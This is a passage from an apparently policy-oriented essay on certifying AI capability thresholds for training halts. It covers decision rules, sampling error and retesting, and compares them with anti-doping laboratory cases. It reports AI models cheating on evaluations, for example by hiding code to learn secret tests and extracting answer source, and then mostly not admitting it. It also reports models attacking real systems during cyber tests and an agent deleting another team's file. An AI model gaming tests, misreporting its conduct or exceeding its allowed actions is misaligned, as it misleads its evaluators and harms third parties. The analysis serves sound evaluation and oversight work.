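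Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then concluded that the company was real and stopped.

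The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the connection until late July. Anthropic had begun reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. The review missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

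Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that Anthropic should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A certifier who reads transcripts to decide whether a low score is valid could easily make the same mistake of relying too heavily on what the model says it believes.

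The four incidents involved only seven runs, so failures this serious appear to be rare. But experienced testers had a basic setting wrong for months, and they found the error by reading transcripts, not from the scores. The affected runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. A scorer could mark a run that went after the wrong target as a failure, discard it, or treat the real break-in as evidence of more ability than the exercise was meant to measure.

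Other setup errors have affected scores more directly. A misconfiguration made one AISI cyber test impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems. A scorer unaware of the fault would have recorded an ordinary failure. Internet access can inflate scores. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published solution in 71% of trials. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network.

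### Who can run the test well

The developer knows the model best. Its engineers can build a suitable harness, fine-tune the model for the tasks and prepare a version that doesn't refuse. Apollo accepts that outsiders could not feasibly match the developer's knowledge of its own training runs. But a developer facing a halt has good reason to stop trying to raise the model's score once it reaches 59%, and outsiders have little reason to trust safety claims that rest on private information.

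Outside testers have less to gain from a low score, though a firm that depends on developers for contracts or access is not fully independent. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) reported that few organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that the lack of technical standards made their methods inconsistent. Involving an outsider also does not guarantee a sound setup. The misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular arose because the two organisations shared the work.

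Some outside reviewers have had no access to a model before its release, some have had less than a week, and others more than 20 working days. AISI received Mythos Preview checkpoints to test. For its investigation of the four incidents, METR got an initial eight weeks, transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permission for Anthropic's staff to share confidential information. METR (2026) reports that deeper access in an earlier project let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its previous work had needed. These arrangements are among the best so far, and they depended on companies agreeing to them.

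Apollo describes two ways for outsiders to test a model during training. They can send the developer a fixed set of tests to run, or the developer can let them query checkpoints remotely. Remote access is better for finding hidden abilities because testers can follow up on surprising results. But either arrangement could reveal secret test tasks to the developer. Running the tests on neutral hardware instead would require the developer to hand over the weights, which are among its most valuable property.

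### What a standard protocol settles

A written protocol can remove many of these choices, especially if everyone agrees on it before the test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, for example, specifies the tools, names the harness, and limits a model to 2 million tokens of new material and 20 million of reused material per task. It excludes 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on Epoch AI's systems. Models have no network access, and Epoch AI deletes the later history of each software project so they can't look up the human solution.

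Terminal-Bench 4.0 also sets the time, processing power and memory for each task. Its maintainers first gave the tasks far more of each than they needed, then looked for reasonable limits that left the scores unchanged. AISI's *Science of Evaluations* pages include a structured protocol for experiments on elicitation.

Protocols go out of date, as test suites do. Epoch AI upgraded its harness, environments and token limits in February 2026, and scores rose significantly on the same tasks. If a law had named the suite but not the version of the protocol, the upgrade would have made its threshold easier to reach without the models changing. When the agency adopts a new version of the suite, it should therefore adopt the protocol and threshold at the same time.

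An old protocol will also understate the capabilities of new models that make better use of tools and computing time. As with the choice of harness, it is safer to treat the protocol as a minimum. A tester could then give the model better tools or a higher token cap, but could not rely on a low score from a setup weaker than the law requires.

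## Deciding what an ambiguous result means

Suppose the tester follows the protocol, nobody disputes the setup, and the model solves 57 of the 100 tasks. That score is below the sample clause's 60%, but another 100 tasks of the same kind might have given 52 or 63, so someone has to decide how sure the certifier must be before training stops.

### Sampling error and the decision rule

Treat the 100 tasks as a random draw from a large pool of similar ones, and assume that success on one task tells us nothing about success on another. The standard error, which measures how far luck typically moves a score, is then

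√(0.57 × 0.43 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.05

or about 5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 47% to 67%. If testers repeated the exercise many times with fresh tasks, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true rate, meaning the share of the whole pool it would solve.

The decision rule turns the score and its uncertainty into "crossed" or "not crossed". A point-estimate rule uses only the score and stops training if it reaches 60%. An upper-bound rule stops training if the top of the interval reaches 60%, and a lower-bound rule stops it only if the bottom reaches 60%. With a score of 57, the upper-bound rule stops training and the other two let it continue. With a score of 63, the point-estimate rule also stops training, and only the lower-bound rule lets it continue.

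| Decision rule | Lowest score that stops training | Chance of stopping a model with a true rate of 50% | Chance of missing a model with a true rate of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 51 | 46% | under 0.1% |
| Point estimate | 60 | 3% | 1% |
| Lower bound | 70 | under 0.1% | 45% |

The choice of rule moves the effective threshold by 19 points, although the threshold written in the law remains 60%. That shift is nearly twice the range produced by the choice of suite version, tools and scoring. At the hypothetical pace of 25 points a month, it amounts to about three weeks of training.

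The choice of rule also determines who bears the burden of proof. Under the upper-bound rule, the company must show that its model is below the threshold, which takes a score of 50 or less. Under the lower-bound rule, the regulator must show that the model is above it. Anti-doping laboratories do something similar when they add a safety margin to a limit before reporting a violation. A point-estimate rule puts the burden on neither side, so chance decides close cases.

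Real results can have ranges just as wide. METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. All three rules would clear that model under an eight-hour limit, but the upper-bound rule would stop it under a four-hour limit.

A longer test narrows the interval, but slowly. A score of 57% rules out a true rate of 60% only if the suite has at least about 1,050 tasks. The interval may also be too narrow because it assumes that the tasks are independent. Suppose the 100 tasks come in 20 groups of five, each group built on the same piece of software, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.5. The standard error rises from 5 points to about 8.6, and the interval for a score of 57% becomes 40% to 74%. Whoever calculates the interval has to decide which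 tasks are related and how closely. If the halt rule uses the interval's upper or lower bound, those decisions can determine whether training stops.

### Retesting

A company that gets an unwelcome score will ask for another test. Suppose a score of 60% or more triggers a halt, and a model's true rate is 62%, so the halt should apply. On a fresh draw of 100 tasks, the model has about a 30% chance of scoring below 60%. If the company may test three times, each on a fresh draw, and use the lowest score, its chance of escaping the halt rises to about 66% (1 − 0.7³).

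A regulator could do the same in reverse. A model with a true rate of 57% has about a 31% chance of scoring 60 or more on one test, and about a 67% chance of doing so at least once in three tests.

These figures assume a new set of tasks each time, independent results, and no change in the model or the setup. Most retests would reuse the same tasks, so their results would not be independent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

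Suppose the model in the example always solves 45 of the 100 tasks, always fails 21, and has an even chance of solving each of the other 34. It still averages 62, but its score varies less between runs. The chance of scoring below 60 is now 20% on a single run and 48% on at least one of three runs. Retesting still helps the company a good deal, though less than the simple calculation suggests.

The clause in the example is also ambiguous. If "scores 60% or more" refers to these particular 100 tasks, testers can make the average as precise as they like by repeating the runs. If it refers to the model's ability on tasks of this type, repeating the runs won't remove the error that comes from which tasks happened to be chosen. The standard error of 5 points applies only to this broader reading. For a model whose results vary between runs on 34 of the tasks, the run-to-run error on the fixed suite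 is about 2.9 points.

The broader reading better fits the purpose of a halt, because the 100 tasks are not themselves the danger. But the narrower reading is easier to administer, and a legislature could reasonably choose it if it also set the threshold low enough to allow for an unlucky choice of tasks.

Averaging every run removes most of the advantage of asking for more runs. If the model with a true rate of 62% takes three fresh tests and the average counts, its chance of scoring below 60 is about 22%, compared with 66% if the lowest score counts. The number of runs must still be fixed before anyone sees a score. Otherwise the company can ask for another run whenever the average is just above 60 and stop when it falls below.

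### Successes obtained by cheating

More runs do not settle a disagreement about what counts as a success. The sample run's score was 61 or 59, depending on whether the scorer counted the two tasks where the model exploited the checker. If the scorer drops those tasks from the suite instead, the model has solved 59 of 98, or 60.2%, and must stop.

METR met this problem on a much larger scale in June 2026. Its main measure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of software task at which a model has a 50% chance of success, with length measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR estimates it by fitting a curve that shows how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. In some cases it hid code in intermediate submissions to find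 out what was in a secret set of tests. In another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

With a limit of 24 hours and a point-estimate rule, the model is below the limit if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual treatment, and above it under the other two treatments. METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It judged that the model did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. This is a sensible way to assess risk, but it requires judgment and can't be applied mechanically.

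Counting a cheated task as a failure makes sense for research, because the model did not do what the task was meant to measure, but it doesn't show that the model couldn't have done the task honestly. Discarding the runs avoids guessing, but it can remove the most informative evidence. Discarding Sol's runs left METR with no data on several long tasks, and in a separate report METR also found cheating among apparently successful runs on long tasks. Counting the runs as successes overstates ordinary programming skill. But if the halt is meant to prevent loss of control, the drafters should worry about, among other things, a model's skill at finding holes in a test environment.

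People also have to decide what counts as cheating. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then decide the scores. Some cases are hard to classify. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. The agent did free up the space, but a scorer would have to decide whether the task included an unstated duty to leave other people's files alone.

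Asking a model whether it cheated is not much use. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that most models would not admit to it afterwards. Across 475 runs each on AISI's cyber tests, the cheating rate was 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. Sampling error could account for the gap between GPT-5.4 and Sol. AISI treats rates like these as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases.

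The effect of the treatment depends heavily on the model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which agents cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal adds rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are rough because there are only 25 scenarios, and the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

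The scenarios test behaviour rather than capability, so the rates would not carry over exactly to a suite like the one in the sample clause. But if a model cheated on 62.8% of its tasks and every case counted as a failure, it could not score above 37.2%, however capable it was. A company near the threshold would then benefit from a model that cheats. I think this is a good reason not to copy METR's usual treatment into a halt law.

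A better rule would make the tester close the loophole and run the affected tasks again. Tasks the model then solves honestly would count as successes, and tasks it fails would count as failures. Some models will find a new loophole each time, so the rule would have to limit the number of repairs. Counting any tasks still in doubt as successes would give the company a reason to train its model not to cheat.

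### Results beyond the range of the test

A test can also be too easy to show how far above a threshold a model is. Fitting METR's curve requires tasks that the model fails. If it solves almost everything, the 50% point lies beyond the longest tasks, but the data give little idea where. This is why the interval for Sol could extend to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

In May 2026, METR's tests of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached the most that its task suite could measure. The Decoder reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, so METR gives no precise estimates above 16 hours. The suite could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best public ones. A certifier could therefore have found with some confidence that a model had exceeded a limit of eight hours. For a limit of 40 hours, the software would still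 have produced an estimate, but the certifier would have had almost no evidence to judge by.

Setting the limit well inside the tested range works only until models saturate the suite. METR has since added much longer tasks and, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), more open-ended ones, so the 16-hour limit belongs to the older suite. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe AI R&D-relevant capabilities as getting harder to measure.

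The estimate also depends on how analysts model the data, especially near the edge of the range. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need to complete it. Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty hardly changes between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

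The times for human workers are also uncertain. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded, leaving out those who tried and failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for the failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A model at 12 hours would move to between 15.4 and 17.6 hours, so a 15-hour limit would stop it only after the correction. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

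The growth rate was much steadier, with the horizon's doubling time changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At one doubling every four months, the pace Newsroom America gives for METR's original plot, the correction for failed attempts would bring a halt forward by about six to ten weeks. The factor of 2.3 could move the halt by nearly five months in either direction. Extra runs by the AI would not reduce that error, because it comes from the people.

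### Tests that disagree

Extra runs can even make it clearer that tests disagree. Newsroom America reports that METR's November 2026 update included tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Meanwhile, performance on tasks that a computer can check kept improving exponentially.

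If a halt is meant to stop the automation of AI research, a certifier could cite a model's coding results to show that it has crossed the threshold, or its experiment-design results to show that it hasn't. Both sets of results may be accurate, because research requires both abilities. Someone has to decide whether a model that can write and debug experiments, but can't choose good ones, is close enough to the danger the law was meant to prevent. I expect such a model would greatly help a small group of researchers who chose the experiments themselves.

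A mechanical rule for combining tests affects how often they produce the wrong result. Suppose the law uses five tests with independent errors, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a dangerous model. If any one test can trigger the halt, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If all five must agree, the chance that they detect a dangerous model is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Real tests share some of their errors, so both figures are off by an amount that somebody would need to estimate.

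A law could tie each test to a separate danger, to avoid averaging results that measure different things. A model that crossed the threshold for biological weapons would then trigger a halt regardless of its coding score. Several tests of the same ability could still conflict, and the drafters would have to rank them or name someone to weigh them.

### How developers have settled doubt

Anthropic applied something close to the upper-bound rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections against theft and misuse. The relevant threshold was whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer clearly rule it out, as it had for earlier models.

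That decision was cautious, and the error it risked was fairly minor. If Opus 4 was below the threshold, Anthropic had spent money on security it did not yet need and made the model refuse some harmless questions, but it could still sell the model and train the next one. The same standard would be much harder to accept if it triggered a halt, and the company's later trouble with ambiguous biology results suggests that the standard would apply often.

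In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on tests of AI research ability that the tests could no longer show it was below the next threshold. So Anthropic asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, and they said no. The researchers were probably as well placed as anyone to judge, but they worked for the company that would bear the consequences of their answer.

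In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biology threshold, which covers novel chemical or biological weapons. It already treated the earlier Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, which covers known weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in capability in advance.

Any decision rule based on a snapshot can give an answer that soon goes out of date. A model that scores 57 and gains 25 points a month will reach a threshold of 60 in about four days. If the next test is a month away, a finding that the model has "not crossed" will be out of date for most of that month. A cautious rule should therefore add a margin for expected progress before the next test as well as one for sampling error, though neither would cover an unexpected jump.

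A bare verdict of "not crossed" also leaves the burden of proof unclear. It might mean that the evidence showed the model was below the threshold, or only that it failed to show the model was above it. The difference matters little for a weak model but becomes important as models approach the threshold. A certifier should have to state which finding the evidence supports.

### Who should bear the cost of doubt

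The default rule settles what happens when nobody can tell. A simple calculation shows what each default implies about costs. Let p be the chance that the model is really over the threshold. Stopping it makes sense when

p × cost of missing a crossing > (1 − p) × cost of a needless halt

If missing a crossing is nine times as bad as stopping unnecessarily, training should stop once p exceeds 10%. With no other evidence about the model, that happens at a score of about 54. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is a score of 60.

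At the edge of the upper-bound rule, p is about 2.5%, so stopping training there makes sense only if missing a crossing is at least 39 times as bad as a needless halt. The lower-bound rule implies that a needless halt is 39 times as bad as a missed crossing. These ratios come from the scientific habit of using 95% intervals, and a legislature that adopts either rule without doing the calculation may be endorsing a trade-off that none of its members would accept.

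The case for a cautious default is that a company can restart a halted run, but a catastrophe may be impossible to undo. However, a needless halt leaves chips idle, delays useful products, and may let less careful rivals catch up if the law doesn't bind them. Frequent false alarms would also give opponents a good argument for repealing the law.

Incentives are another reason for caution. Under a lower-bound rule, a company benefits from a poor test. If the suite shrank from 100 tasks to 25, the score needed to stop training would rise from 70% to 80%. Under an upper-bound rule, the same change would lower it from 51% to 44%, so the company would want a longer and better test. But a better test may not exist. When no available test can rule out a danger, a rule of "stop unless ruled out" stops every capable model, and whoever may grant exceptions makes the real decision.

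For a costly halt, a graded response seems better than either extreme. Under the sample clause, training could continue after a score of 50 or less, and could stop after a score of 70 or more until the certifier lifts the halt. For a score in between, training would pause for up to two weeks while the tester ran 400 fresh tasks, which would narrow the doubtful range to roughly 55% to 65%. If the result was still in that range, the halt would continue as the cautious default.

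The company would lose at most two weeks if the test cleared it, and the certifier could not keep asking for one more run. But somebody would have to write 400 new tasks for each doubtful case and keep them secret. If the testing agency ran late, keeping training halted by default would punish a company that had not caused the delay, while letting training resume would reward one that had obstructed the test. The clause would have to give the agency a deadline and name someone outside the agency to decide who had caused the delay.

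## How anti-doping laboratories use judgement under strict liability

For more than two decades, sport has enforced a rule much like the sample clause. If a laboratory finds a banned substance in an athlete's urine or blood, the athlete has normally committed a violation, whatever the explanation. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) writes the rules, national agencies and sports federations apply them, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) hears appeals. These bodies have had to deal with faulty tests, retests, borderline results and corrupt testers, often in public.

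WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, holds athletes strictly liable for prohibited substances in their bodies. Athletes have a personal duty to keep these substances out, and a violation doesn't require proof of intent, negligence or knowledge. Any reported quantity is enough unless WADA has set a limit for the substance. Refusing to give a sample without a compelling reason is also a violation.

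Fault still affects the penalty. Athletes who show they bore no fault can avoid a ban, although they have committed the violation and usually lose their result from that event.

The list of banned substances also depends on judgement. WADA can add a substance if it decides that the substance meets two of three criteria: it may improve performance, it may harm the athlete's health, or its use violates "the spirit of sport". Athletes cannot challenge that decision.

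### From the bottle to the hearing

An anti-doping organisation, usually a national agency or a federation, chooses which athlete to test, on what day and for which substances. The athlete produces the urine while a collection officer watches, then divides it between two bottles, A and B, and seals them. The laboratory receives a code number but no name.

WADA's *International Standard for Laboratories* (2026), which replaces the 2021 version on 1 January, governs the laboratory's own work. Staff must not try to identify the athlete. If a bottle is leaking or the numbers don't match, the laboratory has to ask the organisation that ordered the test whether to go ahead, so the organisation can prevent a result without having to dispute one. If no answer comes within seven days, the laboratory should report the sample as "not analysed", though it may analyse it anyway, for instance if it suspects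 that someone swapped the urine.

Chemists first screen the A sample for anything suspicious and then run a more exact confirmation test. They may repeat the confirmation if a quality check fails, if another substance interferes or if the result is inconclusive. The new result replaces the old one, and the laboratory must document its reasons for repeating the test. It may repeat an analysis any number of times before it reports a result. After the anti-doping organisation charges the athlete, further tests need the athlete's consent or a hearing body's approval.

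Two certifying scientists must separately review every adverse finding before the laboratory reports it. They have to consider whether contamination, sample decay or the body's own chemistry could explain the result. They may ask another laboratory for a second opinion, but their own laboratory remains responsible for the conclusion.

The athlete can then ask for the B sample to be analysed. The athlete or an independent witness watches staff open the bottle. If the B sample does not confirm the A result, the finding becomes negative. This protects athletes well against mix-ups and contamination of the A bottle. But the same laboratory normally tests both bottles, so a systematic fault in its method can affect both results.

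Two competent laboratories can read a sample differently. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) case *TAS 2007/A/1444 UCI c/Iban Mayo & RFEC* concerned a Spanish cyclist whose A sample contained synthetic EPO, a hormone that raises the number of red blood cells. A laboratory in Ghent tested part of the B sample and, with a second opinion from Sydney, called the result inconclusive. A Paris laboratory tested another part and found EPO. The Spanish federation had cleared Mayo, but the UCI, cycling's world federation, appealed, and CAS imposed a two-year ban.

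From this point, other people make the decisions. The anti-doping organisation checks whether the athlete has a medical exemption and decides whether to bring a charge. A hearing panel rules on the violation and the penalty, and either side can appeal. WADA can also appeal if it thinks a national body has been too lenient.

Panels presume that an accredited laboratory followed the standard. An athlete can rebut this by showing that the laboratory departed from the standard in a way that could reasonably have caused the positive result. The anti-doping organisation must then prove that the departure did not cause the positive result. Panels also presume that test methods and limits approved by WADA are scientifically valid, and an athlete who wants to dispute them must notify WADA first.

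### Salbutamol and the guard band

For most banned substances, the laboratory only has to establish that the substance is present. Salbutamol, an asthma drug, is different because athletes may inhale a limited amount. German Sport University Cologne's *β2-agonists* sets out the rules in force since January 2026, which allow 1,600 micrograms over 24 hours, with no more than 600 in any eight hours. A laboratory cannot see how much an athlete inhaled, so it compares the concentration in the urine with a threshold of 1,000 nanograms per millilitre.

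Every measurement has some error, and an athlete whose true concentration is 990 might measure 1,010. Laboratories therefore use a higher figure, the decision limit:

decision limit = threshold + guard band

guard band = 1.645 × standard uncertainty of the measurement

With a factor of 1.645, the laboratory can be at least 95% confident that a result above the decision limit comes from a sample above the threshold. WADA allows a standard uncertainty of up to 100 nanograms for salbutamol, and multiplying that by 1.645 gives a guard band of about 165. WADA rounds the resulting limit up to 1,200.

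The laboratory measures three portions of the A sample and averages them. It reports an adverse finding if the average is over 1,200. If the average is between 1,000 and 1,200, it reports a negative finding but recommends that the anti-doping organisation consider the athlete for targeted testing. An athlete whose average is 1,150 has probably exceeded the threshold but goes unpunished, because the guard band resolves doubt in favour of the accused. A lower-bound rule for an AI halt would do the same. For drugs like salbutamol, the B analysis only has to confirm that the drug is present and doesn't repeat the measurement.

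A guard band allows for errors in measuring the drug's concentration in urine, but not for uncertainty about how much the athlete took. The same dose can produce different readings, because dehydration concentrates urine and people excrete the drug at different rates. Laboratories now correct for concentrated urine, and an athlete over the limit can try to prove in a controlled study that a permitted dose caused the reading.

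The cyclist Chris Froome's case depended on this second kind of uncertainty. A sample from the 2017 Tour of Spain contained 2,000 nanograms. Correcting for concentrated urine lowered this to 1,429, still over the decision limit. Froome said he had stayed within the permitted dose. WADA accepted that no study could reproduce his condition during the race, and the UCI closed the case in July 2018. Another cyclist, Diego Ulissi, received a nine-month ban after a 2014 sample measured 1,900. The two men's circumstances differed, but neither outcome depended on the measurement alone.

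### Results that call for expert opinion

Laboratories can also report some results as atypical findings, which do not yet count as positive and which the anti-doping organisation must investigate. WADA allows this for traces of some banned drugs that farmers give to cattle, because athletes can absorb them by eating the meat. If contaminated meat cannot explain the result, the finding becomes adverse. For certain other substances, WADA sets a minimum reporting level, which athletes cannot challenge, and laboratories normally ignore anything below it.

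The Athlete Biological Passport relies much more on judgement. It tests for the effects of doping, so it can catch an athlete whose body has already cleared the drug. Laboratories measure markers such as haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in blood. Software then uses the athlete's earlier results to predict the range that should contain 99% of that person's results without doping, and flags values outside it.

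A flag doesn't prove doping, since a clean athlete has almost a 10% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent tests. An expert who doesn't know the athlete's name therefore reviews the profile. If doping looks likely, two more experts join, and the case goes ahead only if all three agree. They must consider other causes, such as altitude training or illness, and they review the profile again after the athlete offers an explanation.

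Passport cases also involve a different charge, the use of a banned substance or method. WADA allows anti-doping organisations to prove use by any reliable means, including conclusions drawn from a series of samples. Because the case does not rest on finding a substance in a sample, strict liability for its presence does not apply, and the rule depends openly on expert opinion. An AI capability test is more like the passport than like a steroid test, because testers infer an ability from what the model does.

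### When laboratories get it wrong

Floyd Landis won the 2006 Tour de France and then tested positive for testosterone, but he maintained that he was innocent. A Paris laboratory first compared his testosterone level with that of a related hormone. It then measured the carbon-13 in the testosterone, because synthetic testosterone usually contains slightly less of this heavier isotope. Lawrence Journal-World's *Landis banned for doping* reports that two of three arbitrators found the first test broke WADA's rules but accepted the second. The third arbitrator, Christopher Campbell, thought the laboratory's documents were "so filled with errors" that they could not support the finding, according to *Floyd Landis vs. USADA verdict is in* (2007).

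At Landis's request, technicians had also reprocessed the laboratory's raw data while an expert chosen by the panel observed (*CAS 2007/A/1394 Floyd Landis v/ USADA*, 2008). The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) then upheld the ban. Its ruling was unanimous, unlike the earlier split decision, which had criticised the laboratory (Zalewski, *CAS delivers final blow to Landis legal challenge*, 2008). In 2010 Landis admitted to years of doping, though he still denied using testosterone during that Tour.

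The rules have become harder on athletes since Landis's case. According to the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2007/A/1394 Floyd Landis v. USADA*, an athlete then only had to show that the laboratory had departed from the standard, and the other side had to prove that the error was harmless. Athletes must now also show that the departure could reasonably have caused the result. This requirement stops a trivial error from clearing someone who doped. But an outsider may struggle to show what an error could have caused, and WADA does not require laboratories to hand over validation data for methods within their accreditation.

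Around the same time, the American sprinter LaTasha Jenkins won a case before the American Arbitration Association. *AAA 2008 no. 30 190 00199 07 Latasha Jenkins* (2008) records 7.80 nanograms per millilitre of a by-product of the steroid nandrolone, more than three times the decision limit of 2.32. The arbitrators cleared Jenkins because the laboratories had broken a rule that different analysts must test the A and B samples. This outcome makes more sense if the B sample is meant to be an independent check, because one analyst can make the same mistake twice. It looks too generous if the only question is whether the steroid was present.

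In the case of Andrus Veerpalu, an Estonian Olympic skiing champion, the problem was the limit for a positive test. A test found signs of synthetic growth hormone in 2011, and the International Ski Federation banned Veerpalu for three years. The body makes several forms of growth hormone, and an injection changes the ratio between them. WADA set its limits by studying the ratios in people who had not doped. According to FasterSkier, WADA aimed to be 99.99% certain that a positive was not false, so about one clean athlete in 10,000 would exceed the limit.

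In *CAS 2011/A/2566 Andrus Veerpalu v. International Ski Federation* (2013), the Court of Arbitration for Sport accepted that the test for human growth hormone was reliable, but found that the federation had not proved that the decision limits for a positive result were reliable. The panel had concerns about small samples, the exclusion of some data and the statistical models. It overturned the ban, while noting many signs that Veerpalu had taken the hormone.

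Growth-hormone testing stopped until WADA had addressed the statistics. In November 2014 CAS banned the Finnish skier Juha Lallukka for two years after a positive test from 2011. WADA said the ruling "fully answers all the issues" from the earlier case, as AP (2014) reported. But the Asser International Sports Law Blog called the court's approach to the limits "rather erratic".

Veerpalu's objection would be stronger against the sample clause. Researchers could improve the growth-hormone limits by testing more athletes who had not doped, but nobody has a large collection of AI models already known to be safe or dangerous. A company could therefore accept every score on the suite and still ask what evidence supports a threshold of 60%.

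### The same positive test, different consequences

In January 2021, 23 Chinese swimmers tested positive for trimetazidine, a heart drug, at a national meet. Many of them had stayed at the same hotel, and Chinese investigators later found traces of the drug in its kitchen. China's anti-doping agency, CHINADA, concluded that the swimmers had absorbed it by accident and brought no charges. WADA reviewed the file and did not appeal. Some of the swimmers won medals at the Tokyo Olympics that summer. The public learned of the tests only in April 2024, when journalists reported them.

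WADA said that the low concentrations and the pattern of results fitted contamination, that it had no evidence to refute that explanation, and that its lawyers had advised against an appeal. The US Anti-Doping Agency accused WADA and CHINADA of a cover-up. It argued that under strict liability CHINADA should have suspended the swimmers provisionally, declared violations and published them, even if nobody was at fault. It also remained unclear how a prescription heart drug had got into a hotel kitchen.

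WADA appointed Eric Cottier, a retired Swiss prosecutor, to investigate. He found no sign of bias towards China and thought WADA's decision not to appeal was reasonable, but he criticised parts of the procedure. The US agency's argument about the rules seems the better one, since a contaminated meal is relevant to the athlete's fault but not to whether there was a violation, which depends only on what was in the sample. But CHINADA's decision stood because nobody with the power to challenge it did. WADA's *2027 International Standard for Results Management* adds an article under which an independent expert reviews certain cases.

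Jannik Sinner's case went through the stages that the swimmers' cases skipped. The Italian tennis player twice tested positive for traces of the steroid clostebol in March 2024. He blamed a massage from a member of his team who had used a spray containing the drug. The ITIA (2025), tennis's integrity agency, accepted this as the source. An independent tribunal found that Sinner bore no fault or negligence, so he received no ban, but he lost his results from one tournament.

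WADA accepted that Sinner had not meant to cheat but appealed on the question of fault, seeking a ban of up to two years, according to ANSA's *Sinner accepts 3-mt ban in WADA deal over clostebol* (2025). In February 2025, before CAS heard the case, the two sides settled on a three-month ban. CBS News reports that WADA held an athlete responsible for his entourage's negligence. Sinner said he had always accepted responsibility for his team. The ban ran from 9 February to 4 May, between the Australian and French Opens, so he missed no Grand Slam tournament. Novak Djokovic said that most players he had spoken to thought the process unfair and suspected favouritism.

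Strict liability established the violation in this case but left wide room for judgement over the penalty. Nobody disputed what the laboratory had found in the two samples, yet the tribunal imposed no ban, WADA asked for a ban of up to two years, and the case was settled with a three-month ban.

### Moscow and Sochi

The laboratory's honesty was not in question in most of these disputes. Richard McLaren, one of the two arbitrators who ruled against Landis in 2007, later investigated a dishonest laboratory in Moscow. He reported in 2016 that when the laboratory found a positive sample, it told the sports ministry, which decided whether to protect the athlete. If the ministry chose to do so, the laboratory reported the sample as negative. McLaren concluded that more than 1,000 athletes had been involved in or benefited from the wider scheme between 2011 and 2015.

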